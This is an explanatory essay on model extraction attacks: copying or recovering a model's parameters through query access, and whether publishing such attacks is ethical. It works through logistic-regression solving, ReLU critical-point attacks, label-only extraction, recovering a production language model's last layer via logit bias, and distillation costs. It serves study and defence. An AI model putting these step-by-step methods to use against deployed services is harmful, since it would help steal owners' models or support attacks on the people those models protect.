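# Model extraction attacks and the ethics of publishing them

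## What model extraction is and why papers about it raise ethical questions

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine learning model, or recovering the numbers inside it, by sending the model chosen inputs and studying its outputs. In 2021, reviewers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, flagged a theory paper on the subject, Chen, Klivans and Meka's *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, for a separate ethics review. Chen, Klivans and Meka acknowledged in their reply, quoted in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), that the dangers of designing algorithms for model extraction "are very real".

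The paper contains a proof about networks much simpler than the ones AI companies sell, and it doesn't attack any product. Reviewers might still worry about what an outsider can learn from a model's answers and what the outsider could do with that knowledge.

### Models, parameters and prediction services

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text.

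A model's parameters are the numbers that determine which function it computes. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its d + 1 parameters are the d weights and the constant. Training finds good values for them from examples with known answers. A neural network does much the same arithmetic in layers, with many more parameters, and its designers also choose an architecture, which includes the number of layers and the type of unit in each.

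Good parameters are expensive to find, so many owners keep them secret and sell the model's outputs instead. In a prediction service, the model stays on the owner's computers while customers send inputs over the internet and receive outputs, usually for a fee per query. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues surveyed such services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Google let people who had trained a model on its platform charge others at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries to use it. The paper starts from a tension in this arrangement, because anyone who pays can query the model, yet its commercial value depends on nobody else having it.

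A customer of such a service has query access, which means they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but not its internals. (Security researchers also call this black-box access; white-box access means having the parameters themselves.) Each query yields an input and its matching output, as a training example does, but the customer chooses the input, and that choice matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues' algorithm can learn any neural network with one hidden layer, a single layer of units between input and output, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody had an equally general and efficient method for learning from random examples, and earlier results suggested that there may not be one.

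The amount of information in each answer also varies. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the outputs a classifier can return, from a label alone, to a label with a confidence score, up to the raw scores for every class before the model converts them into probabilities. In general, the more a service returns, the easier extraction becomes. For language models, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists the controls users have over generation. Some services let a customer adjust how random the output is or make particular words more likely, and some return probabilities alongside the text.

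### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Later work has largely kept Tramèr and colleagues' definition of the attack. An attacker has black-box access to a target model f and tries to learn a model that closely approximates f, or even matches it, with as few queries as possible. Queries cost money, and Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that a customer who sends very many of them is more likely to attract the owner's attention.

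Security researchers call a full description of the attacker a threat model. It covers the query budget, the form of the answers, and what the attacker knows beforehand. An attacker may know the architecture or have to guess it, and may hold data much like the owner's or none at all. Jagielski and colleagues, for instance, simulated an attacker who held 1.3 million unlabeled public images and targeted a model that its owner had trained on a billion private ones. Any claim about extraction depends heavily on these assumptions. If a method needs every score to sixteen digits, its success is weak evidence that it would work against a service that returns only labels.

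Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers' motives into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's usefulness without paying for it, while an attacker doing reconnaissance studies the model to attack something else. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a model that detects spam or malicious software, where knowing the model can help the sender avoid detection. They also describe attackers who want to learn about the private data a model was trained on, since several methods for doing that work better when the attacker has the model's parameters.

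The attacker's motive affects who is harmed. Theft mostly costs the model's owner money. Reconnaissance against a spam filter harms the people who receive the spam, and reconnaissance against a model trained on health records could harm the patients, who had no say in how to protect the model.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues set out three goals for a copy of a model: accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. Accuracy and fidelity differ where the target model makes mistakes, as in this invented example of a spam filter and two copies of it.

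| Email | Correct answer | Target model | Copy A | Copy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | not spam | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 3 | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 4 | not spam | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 5 | spam | not spam | spam | not spam |
| 6 | not spam | spam | not spam | spam |
| Accuracy | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Fidelity | | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

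Copy A filters spam better than Copy B and even the original, but Copy B is the closer replica because it reproduces both of the original's errors. A thief who wants a working filter would take A, while a spammer would take B because only B shows that the real filter lets through email 5, which is spam.

Let f be the target model, g the copy and y the correct answer to an input x. Accuracy is the probability that g(x) = y when x and y come from the real task. Fidelity is the probability that g(x) = f(x) when x comes from some chosen distribution of inputs. (For models that return scores, Jagielski and colleagues compare only the top label.) The choice of distribution can change the result, so Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data resembling the training data and on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space. A copy might do well on the first and badly on the second.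 Their "extraction accuracy" measures agreement with the target model, so it is fidelity as defined here.

Functional equivalence is the strictest of the goals. It requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, so fidelity is perfect on any distribution. Copy B matches its target on all six emails but could still differ on a seventh. Testing more emails would raise confidence but would not prove equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), even for someone who can read all the weights of both. A claim of functional equivalence therefore has to rest on a mathematical argument about the kind of network in question that states its assumptions.

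Even a functionally equivalent copy of a model may not have the original's parameters. Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 3, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by 2, while another multiplies by 1, applies a ReLU and multiplies by 6. The two give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. A paper's claim that an attack "recovers the weights" of such a network from its answers can therefore mean, at most, that the attack finds one of many networks that behave identically.

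Chen and colleagues' guarantee is closest to fidelity. Their algorithm returns a network whose outputs have a small average squared difference from the target's when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They do not promise to find the original weights, and they explain that no bounded number of queries could do so without further assumptions. A small average error over Gaussian inputs also does not guarantee much about any single input, or about photographs or medical records, which look nothing like Gaussian noise. A reviewer assessing how dangerous the theorem is should begin with this guarantee, which is much narrower than a claim that the attacker gets the model.

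### Attacks that resemble extraction

Recovering training data is a different attack from model extraction, though both can work through query access. It yields a piece of what the model learned from, such as a passage of text or a personal record, rather than a model that can answer new questions. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from commercial language models, and in a few cases whole books from one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

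Sources differ on whether model extraction includes recovering training data. NIST lists training-data extraction and model extraction as separate attacks, whereas *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) treats the first as a branch of the second. The narrower usage seems better for judging harm because a leaked passage affects its author or the person it describes, while a copied model primarily affects its owner. However, model extraction can also expose training data, since some models store training examples as part of their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues found that extracting one such type, kernel logistic regression, revealed significant information about individual training points.

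Model extraction is also different from stealing a weights file. Someone who breaks into the owner's computer and copies the file gets the exact parameters, including details that cannot be determined from queries, and needs no theory of learning. Ordinary computer security, such as access controls, encryption and careful staff, can protect against this theft, but it does not stop extraction, because the attacker uses the same interface as paying customers. Extraction is unnecessary if the owner has already published the weights.

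Side-channel attacks, which measure a physical by-product of the computation such as its timing or the power that a chip draws, fall somewhere in between. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies them as extraction attacks. But an attacker with a probe on the chip has much more than query access, so success under those conditions is poor evidence that a model could be extracted by outsiders who can reach it only over the internet.

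Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this while accusing three competitors of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Distilling somebody else's model by querying it is one way to carry out model extraction.

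### Why publication is contested

Defenders and attackers read the same papers. A paper showing that confidence scores make a model easy to copy can prompt the owner to stop returning them, but a customer may read it first and copy the model. The owner's controls then no longer help much. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the holder of a copy can analyse it offline or retrain it for harmful purposes, free of the original service's access rules and usage limits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might steal proprietary models by such methods, but they argue that understanding why the problem is easy in theory is the first step towards making it provably hard in practice. That is a reasonable hope, but the safeguards they mention are suggestions for later work, and their theorem supplies none of them. The disagreement over publishing is largely about how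 much a given paper adds to what attackers could already do, and whether defenders can act on it sooner than attackers can. It also extends to material released with a paper. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, notified the affected services of their results and also put the source code of their attacks online.

Conferences address ethical questions about a paper through ordinary review, ethics review and the paper's impact statement. In ordinary review, researchers from the same field read a submission and advise on whether its results are correct, new and worth publishing. If an ordinary reviewer flags the submission, ethics reviewers assess it separately. In the impact statement, the authors discuss the paper's possible effects on society. Chen and colleagues wrote theirs as a single paragraph just before the formal mathematics begins.

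## Measuring the attack: recovering a model's parameters from its answers

Each answer from a model gives the attacker an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters. The kind of model and how much of each answer the service returns determine how many equations the attacker needs and whether anyone can solve them in a reasonable time. Researchers call the number of queries needed to learn a model to a given precision its query complexity. For logistic regression, school algebra gives the exact number. For neural networks, the figures come from theorems that hold only under certain conditions or from experiments on particular networks, and both are easy to misread.

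### Solving for a logistic regression

A logistic regression computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and converts it to a probability p. Anyone who sees the p that the service returns can calculate z, because z equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The attacker chose the x's, so the only unknowns are the weights and b, and the equation is linear in them.

Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the secret constant is 0.5. Three queries are enough to find them.

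| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The log-odds in the table come from the unrounded probabilities; an attacker who saw only three decimals would get 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498. In general, d + 1 queries are necessary, and they are sufficient if they give independent equations. If the attacker replaced (0, 1) with (2, 0), w₂ would not appear in any equation, so the attacker could not solve for it.

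Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public data. With d + 1 queries, each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested, and the two models' probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

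With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically. For a five-class regression with 530 unknown parameters, 530 queries gave a copy that matched on every tested input. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters was harder to copy. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.2% of test data but on only 94.3% of inputs spread evenly over the input space. Raising both figures above 99.9% took 11,125 queries. Extra queries don't guarantee an exact copy of such a network, because the solver can settle on a wrong solution that no small adjustment improves.

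A copy can do harm even when the attack falls far short of determining the model's parameters. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries. The copy's probabilities were off by roughly one part in a thousand, which was accurate enough for them to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people in the training data by analysing the copy offline. An earlier method that worked directly on the target would have needed about 800,000 queries. Stating that an attack "does not recover the parameters" therefore does not show that it is harmless.

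### Finding neurons in the slopes of a ReLU network

The graph of a ReLU neuron is two straight pieces joined at zero. The output of a network of these neurons is therefore a chain of straight segments along any straight path through the input space. The slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off, and researchers call these places critical points.

The network F(t) = ReLU(2t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) has a single input. Its slope is 0 until t = 0.5, where the first neuron switches on and raises it to 2. At t = 2, the second neuron switches on and lowers it to 1. An attacker who can query F without seeing the formula finds two breaks, with slope changes of +2 and −1, and infers that there are two neurons. The attacker can find the breaks without searching the whole line. A few queries around t = 0 and t = 1 show that the output follows y = 0 near t = 0 and y = 2t − 1 near t = 1. Those lines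 cross at t = 0.5, and one more query there confirms the break.

Each break identifies a neuron except for its direction, which the literature calls its sign. For example, ReLU(1 − 2t) is on to the left of 0.5 and off to the right, but it changes the slope by +2 at that point, just as the neuron with the opposite direction does. Two neurons allow four combinations of signs. Here the output is flat on the far left, so only the combination with both neurons off on that side fits. A layer of n neurons allows 2ⁿ combinations, and for several years finding the right one was the most computationally demanding part of the attack.

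When the model has many inputs, the attacker measures the slope in each input direction on both sides of a critical point and subtracts one side from the other. All the other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so their contributions cancel. If the neuron is ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) and the next layer multiplies it by 5, the slopes change by 15 and −10, so the attacker learns that the weights are in the ratio 3 to −2. The attacker can't separate out the factor of 5 but doesn't need to, since networks that differ only in this scaling behave identically. The attacker can then solve for the neuron's constant, because the input to the ReLU is zero at the critical point.

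### A guarantee for every network with one hidden layer

This procedure works on many trained networks. Chen and colleagues wanted a method that provably works on every network with one hidden layer, including those that someone has built to defeat it. They write the target as

F(x) = s₁ReLU(w₁·x − b₁) + … + s_k ReLU(w_k·x − b_k),

with d inputs and k neurons, where each s is +1 or −1, no weight vector is longer than R and no constant exceeds B. Given exact answers to its queries, their algorithm returns another network with one hidden layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the two is at most ε when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ), meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of those quantities.

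The main obstacle is easiest to see in an example from their paper. Earlier attacks looked for critical points by binary search. They compared the slope at the ends of an interval with the slope in the middle, kept a half in which the slopes differed, and repeated. Now consider

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − c) − ReLU(2x − 2a − c).

With a = 3 and c = 0.01, this function is zero everywhere except for a triangular bump, 0.005 high, between 3 and 3.01. A binary search from −10 to 10 finds a slope of zero at both ends and in the middle, so it can't tell which half contains the bump. To be sure of hitting the bump, the attacker has to place queries no more than 0.01 apart, which takes about 2,000 queries. A bump this small barely affects the average error, but larger weights make it taller without making it wider, and a tall enough bump dominates the average. The query count therefore has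 to depend on the size of the weights, which is why R and B appear in the theorem.

Chen and colleagues get around the problem by proving that such narrow features come only from neurons that nearly duplicate one another. On a random line, the breaks where neurons switch lie close together only when the neurons' weight vectors lie along almost the same axis and their constants nearly match after rescaling. A cluster of such neurons behaves, on average over Gaussian inputs, almost like a linear function or like two neurons facing opposite ways, so the algorithm can treat the cluster as one object without resolving the individual breaks.

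The algorithm cuts a random line into short intervals of equal length and measures the network's slope in every input direction at each interval's midpoint. It then subtracts these measurements for every pair of intervals to produce a long list of candidate neurons. The proof shows that some combination of these candidates, plus a linear function, approximates F. To find that combination, the algorithm queries F at random Gaussian inputs and runs an ordinary least-squares regression.

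A polynomial bound can still be very large. In this algorithm, the length of the intervals shrinks with the 4.5th power of the target error (the square root of the average squared difference), so halving the error multiplies the number of intervals by about 23. The paper gives no query count for any actual network. The theorem shows that networks with one hidden layer are not safe in principle from an attacker who sees exact outputs, but it is poor evidence about how many queries an attack would need in practice.

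### Experiments on deeper networks

Evidence about how much effort extraction takes comes from a series of experiments by cryptographers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued that copying a network resembles breaking a cipher, since in both cases the attacker feeds chosen inputs to a function with secret numbers. They explicitly assume that every neuron is a ReLU and that the attacker knows the architecture, may submit any input, and sees the complete output, a single number computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

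Their attack recovers the first layer from its critical points, computes that layer's output, and then treats the second layer as if it were the first. Deeper layers are harder to recover because about half the neurons in a layer output zero at any given input. A critical point in a deeper layer therefore reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to combine results from several points. Errors also grow with depth. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable, so the researchers had to add a step that makes each recovered layer more precise before starting the next. In the general case, finding the signs required trying every combination.

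| Hidden layers (neurons in each) | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Largest output error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (128) | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 (40, 20) | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 (20, 10, 10) | 1,110 | 230,000 | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest network in the table has the fewest layers, and the attack needed more queries per parameter on deeper networks. Someone who knew only that it "extracts a network with 100,000 parameters" would overestimate how well it works on deep networks.

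Carlini and colleagues also defined success in a way that others can check. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. They tested a billion inputs for δ = 10⁻⁹, and for δ = 0 they calculated an upper bound on ε from the weights. Some copies matched their targets almost perfectly on the tested inputs even though the researchers couldn't align the two sets of weights. They suspect that these networks have more symmetries than reordering and rescaling. This is a good reason to report agreement in outputs separately from agreement in weights.

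Three years later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) appeared to solve the sign problem by replacing the exhaustive search with a polynomial-time method, which it applied to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that this demonstration had recovered only the signs. Nobody had recovered the rest of that network's weights, because the 2023 researchers had assumed that this earlier step was comparatively quick.

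When Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps, they found instead that recovering the weights up to sign took nearly all the time. They extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, they stopped after 36 hours, having recovered six neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

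Their results also varied widely from run to run. For one layer of a small digit classifier, one run took 54 seconds and got every neuron right. Three other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, took over 1,000 seconds each and got four, five and ten neurons wrong. In a network with eight hidden layers, reversing the sign of just five neurons in the second layer cut accuracy to between 55% and 68% of the original's, and a single wrong sign stops the attack from recovering the next layer. Networks trained on real images were slower to extract than networks trained on random data, because many of their neurons rarely switch on.

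Foerster and colleagues add that all the 2020 experiments used networks trained on random data, although the 2020 paper's abstract describes its largest target as a digit classifier. Readers should be able to learn what the target was from the original paper.

*Navigating the Deep* (2025) explains why recovery had stalled at about three layers. In deeper layers, the partial views often supply too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and the attack wrongly assigns critical points from later layers to the layer being recovered. The paper offers fixes for both problems. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) credits it with showing that the complete attack is feasible on trained networks when the attacker sees raw scores.

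### When the service returns only labels

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that returning only the most likely label would easily break their attack. The attack measures changes in the slope of the model's output, and a label has no slope. But an attacker can still find the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the answer changes from, for example, "cat" to "dog". In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker can use the bends instead of the changes in slope.

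Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first method that in theory produces a functionally equivalent copy of a network from labels alone. They report extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), which appeared a month later, describes the previous state of the art as an exponential-time method demonstrated on networks with at most four neurons. Both descriptions can be true, because a neuron in the first layer has one weight for every input, so a few neurons with a very large input can account for many parameters.

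The newer method runs in polynomial time, and its inventors applied it to an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters. According to Ito and colleagues, however, the sign-recovery step in that experiment was a white-box implementation, which read the bends and angles of the boundary from the network's internals. A later version of the paper completed the attack from labels alone, but on a network with 32 inputs whose weights the researchers had specially constructed rather than trained.

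Whether the attack is polynomial is disputed. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo show that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack. The attacker needs to find inputs that switch it off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They propose a workaround that recovers the neuron's weights together with those of the next layer.

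Their 2026 paper reports what they believe to be the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The targets were classifiers of digits and clothing images, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and around 14,000 parameters in total. The attack recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies gave the same label as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 tests. It needed about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. At Google's minimum price from 2016, copying a network would cost about $2.7 million with four hidden layers and $53 million with six, while training a new one from scratch costs next to nothing.

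Other researchers are relaxing other assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes one slow step of the label-only attack, sorting bends by neuron, several orders of magnitude faster. It also extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image network of a type that earlier attacks handled badly. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) targets image networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. Complete recovery from labels still works only on networks with no commercial value, but the trend is clear enough that a reviewer shouldn't treat any one of the 2020 assumptions as a permanent barrier.

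### The last layer of a language model

Language models are harder to extract. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why the methods for ReLU networks don't carry over. A language model takes words as input, so the attacker can't change an input by a millionth and measure the slope. It uses other kinds of units, along with components such as attention that the attacks can't handle. It is also much larger, and its service returns numbers of limited precision. The paper's attack instead starts from the output end of the model and recovers a single layer.

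The last step of a language model multiplies its hidden state, an internal list of h numbers, by a matrix W with l rows and h columns. This produces one score for each of the l tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The model's width, h, is usually a few thousand, while l is in the tens of thousands or more. The lists of l scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts an attacker tries.

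A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens illustrates this. The rows of its matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A prompt that produces the hidden state (1, 2) gets the scores (1, 2, 3, −1), and one that produces (3, 1) gets (3, 1, 4, 2). A third prompt with hidden state (4, 3) gets (4, 3, 7, 1), which is the sum of the first two lists. An attacker who sees only the scores concludes that the width is 2 because every further list is also a weighted sum of the first two.

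If the attacker collects the scores for n prompts in a matrix Q, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, can't exceed h, and it equals h if W and H both have rank h. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the researchers compute the singular values of Q, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

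The same calculation gives W itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix G. The attacker obtains W·G, and no query can determine G, because a model with last layer W·G and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of G would return identical scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates a refinement from the original paper's appendix. Because the model normalises its hidden states to lie on a sphere, G can be narrowed down to rotations and reflections. The 2026 paper can also detect a narrow layer one layer deeper from the shape of the scores, but it does not recover that layer's weights.

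Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the complete list of scores. But OpenAI and Google returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the rest of the scores by combining these two features. With OpenAI's permission, they found the widths of two of its older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and extracted their last layers for $4 and $12. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model cost about $200. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000 and chose not to do so. Both companies have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

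This was the first precise information about a deployed language model's parameters that anyone had obtained through queries, and it cost very little. But it covered only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the largest open model that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested, the last layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. They saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

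### What a paper should report

A useful claim about extraction fits into a sentence or two. For logistic regression, it might read: "If a service returns unrounded probabilities, d + 1 suitably chosen queries determine all d weights and the constant." For the smaller digit classifier that Ito and colleagues extracted, it might read: "We knew the architecture and could submit any input. With 5.3 billion label-only queries, we recovered every neuron that is on for more than 1% of Gaussian inputs, and our copy gave the target's label on 98.5% of Gaussian inputs." A reviewer could then ask how often the two models agree on pictures of digits.

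The description of the architecture should give the number of parameters along with the depth, the width of each layer and the type of unit, because the parameter count alone is not very informative. Foerster and colleagues would add the training data, the training method, the layer under attack and the random seeds. The training data matters because networks trained on random data are much easier to extract.

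An attack can fail if the model's outputs are not precise enough. When Foerster and colleagues tested a neuron's sign, they looked for a change in output that was typically around 10⁻⁹, in answers accurate to about 10⁻¹⁵. A service that prints four decimals would not show this change. Rounding may or may not be a dependable defence, but authors should state how many digits their attack needs and what happens when it gets fewer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did something close to this by working out attacks for several forms of output. They needed one query for every four scores when a service returned the top five probabilities. When it returned no probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries for each score and was less precise.

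Query counts in powers of two mean little to most readers, so authors should convert them into money and time at the prices and speed limits of a real service. Money and time do not always rise together. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues counted tokens, which determine the bill, separately from queries, which determine how long the attack takes when a service limits their rate. An attack that costs $12 poses a different kind of danger from one that would cost $50 million, even if the paper describing the more expensive attack has the stronger theorem. Because the cost can fall, it also helps to say which step accounts for most of it. The label-only attack uses almost all its queries to collect the bends, and Ito and colleagues name that step as the one to improve.

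The paper should also report failures, including layers the attack never recovered and runs that returned wrong neurons. It should disclose any step that used the target's internals, because an outsider cannot yet carry out an attack with even one white-box step. These details will reassure a reviewer who is worried about harm more than a general statement that the work is theoretical, though authors may be reluctant to include them for fear of weakening their results.

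Finally, a reader needs to know the cost of the attacker's best alternative. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues leave open whether recovering exact parameters threatens a model's owner more than training a new model on the old one's answers. That training requires no knowledge of critical points or matrix ranks and already works on the largest models.

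## Measuring the attack: training a copy on a model's answers

Someone who doesn't need the original model's parameters can copy it by distillation rather than algebra, training a second model to match the original's answers to chosen inputs. This is the most common form of model extraction. At best, the copy has high accuracy or high fidelity, but it isn't expected to be functionally equivalent to the original.

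### What a copy learns from each answer

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the copy's answers are from the ones it should give. Suppose the target model returns probabilities p₁, …, p_K for K classes and the copy returns q₁, …, q_K. The usual loss for one query is the cross-entropy,

−(p₁ ln q₁ + … + p_K ln q_K),

and the copier averages it over all the queries. It is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the target's. Researchers call the full list of probabilities a soft label. If the service returns only the most likely class, c, the loss shrinks to one term, −ln q_c, which is lowest when the copy is certain of c.

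In this invented example, an image classifier and two possible copies of it look at the same photograph of a cat.

| | Cat | Lynx | Truck | Loss from the label "cat" | Loss from the full vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Copy A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.357 | 0.746 |
| Copy B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 1.068 |

Copy A matches the target exactly, while Copy B gives "truck" a higher probability than "lynx" for the picture of a cat. A copier who sees only the label "cat" gets the same loss for both, so training doesn't favor A. With the full vector, A has the lower loss, so the copy learns something about lynxes from a picture of a cat. A's loss is 0.746 rather than zero because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the target is certain.

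For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the service usually returns text without probabilities. If the prompt is x and the target's answer consists of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, the loss is

−[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})].

Each term uses the probability that the copy gives to the token the target wrote, given everything before it. This is the label-only loss applied T times. If the service samples each token from the model's probabilities, a copier could estimate those probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but estimating a probability of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 samples. A service that returned probabilities would give it in one answer.

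Longer answers partly make up for this. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single token, which adds one term to the loss. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer, can add hundreds more, and it trains the copy on the steps that lead to the answer. For this reason, several of the companies accused in 2026 supposedly wanted reasoning traces most.

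### What the copier saves and still has to pay for

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) split the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling it and training on it. Someone copying a model still has to pay for training. They tested a common claim or assumption in extraction research, that the copier saves on both data and labels.

In their accounting, an owner who collects n examples at a cost of c each and labels them at a cost of l each pays n(l + c). The copier's total follows the same formula with different numbers, and the price of a query replaces the price of a label. An attack aimed at accuracy makes economic sense only if the copier's total is lower.

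They apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Anyone can gather such photographs from the internet almost for free, and labelling them all through Amazon would cost $2,400. One well-known attack generates artificial photographs instead of using real ones, but it needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. At the minimum price Google set in 2016, the queries would cost $10,000, about four times the cost of labelling the original data. A copier who already has 3,000 of the owner's photographs and sends only those breaks even at $0.80 per answer. The cost of the attack therefore depends mostly on whether the copier has the right inputs.

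Data from the same source as the owner's training data are called in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. The distinction matters because a model's answers in one region don't always show how it behaves in another. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line through the origin. A copier can reproduce the whole line after finding its slope at any point. If the owner adds bends in regions where no real inputs fall, the slopes there give no information about the slope where real inputs do fall. A copier who doesn't know where real inputs fall then has to estimate five numbers instead of one.

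### Testing whether copiers save on data and labels

Shafran and colleagues' baseline attacker has a random subset of the target's training set, sends only those examples to the target, and trains a copy on the answers. They tested this attacker on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | 95.5% | 83.6% |
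| Copy, with 50% of the training data | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Copy, with 10% of the training data | 79.2% | 77.9% |

These copies are good even though the attacker used no special strategy to choose the queries. The researchers also let the attacker add out-of-distribution queries, such as random noise, photographs from other collections or sentences from Wikipedia, up to the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, this improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half the data.

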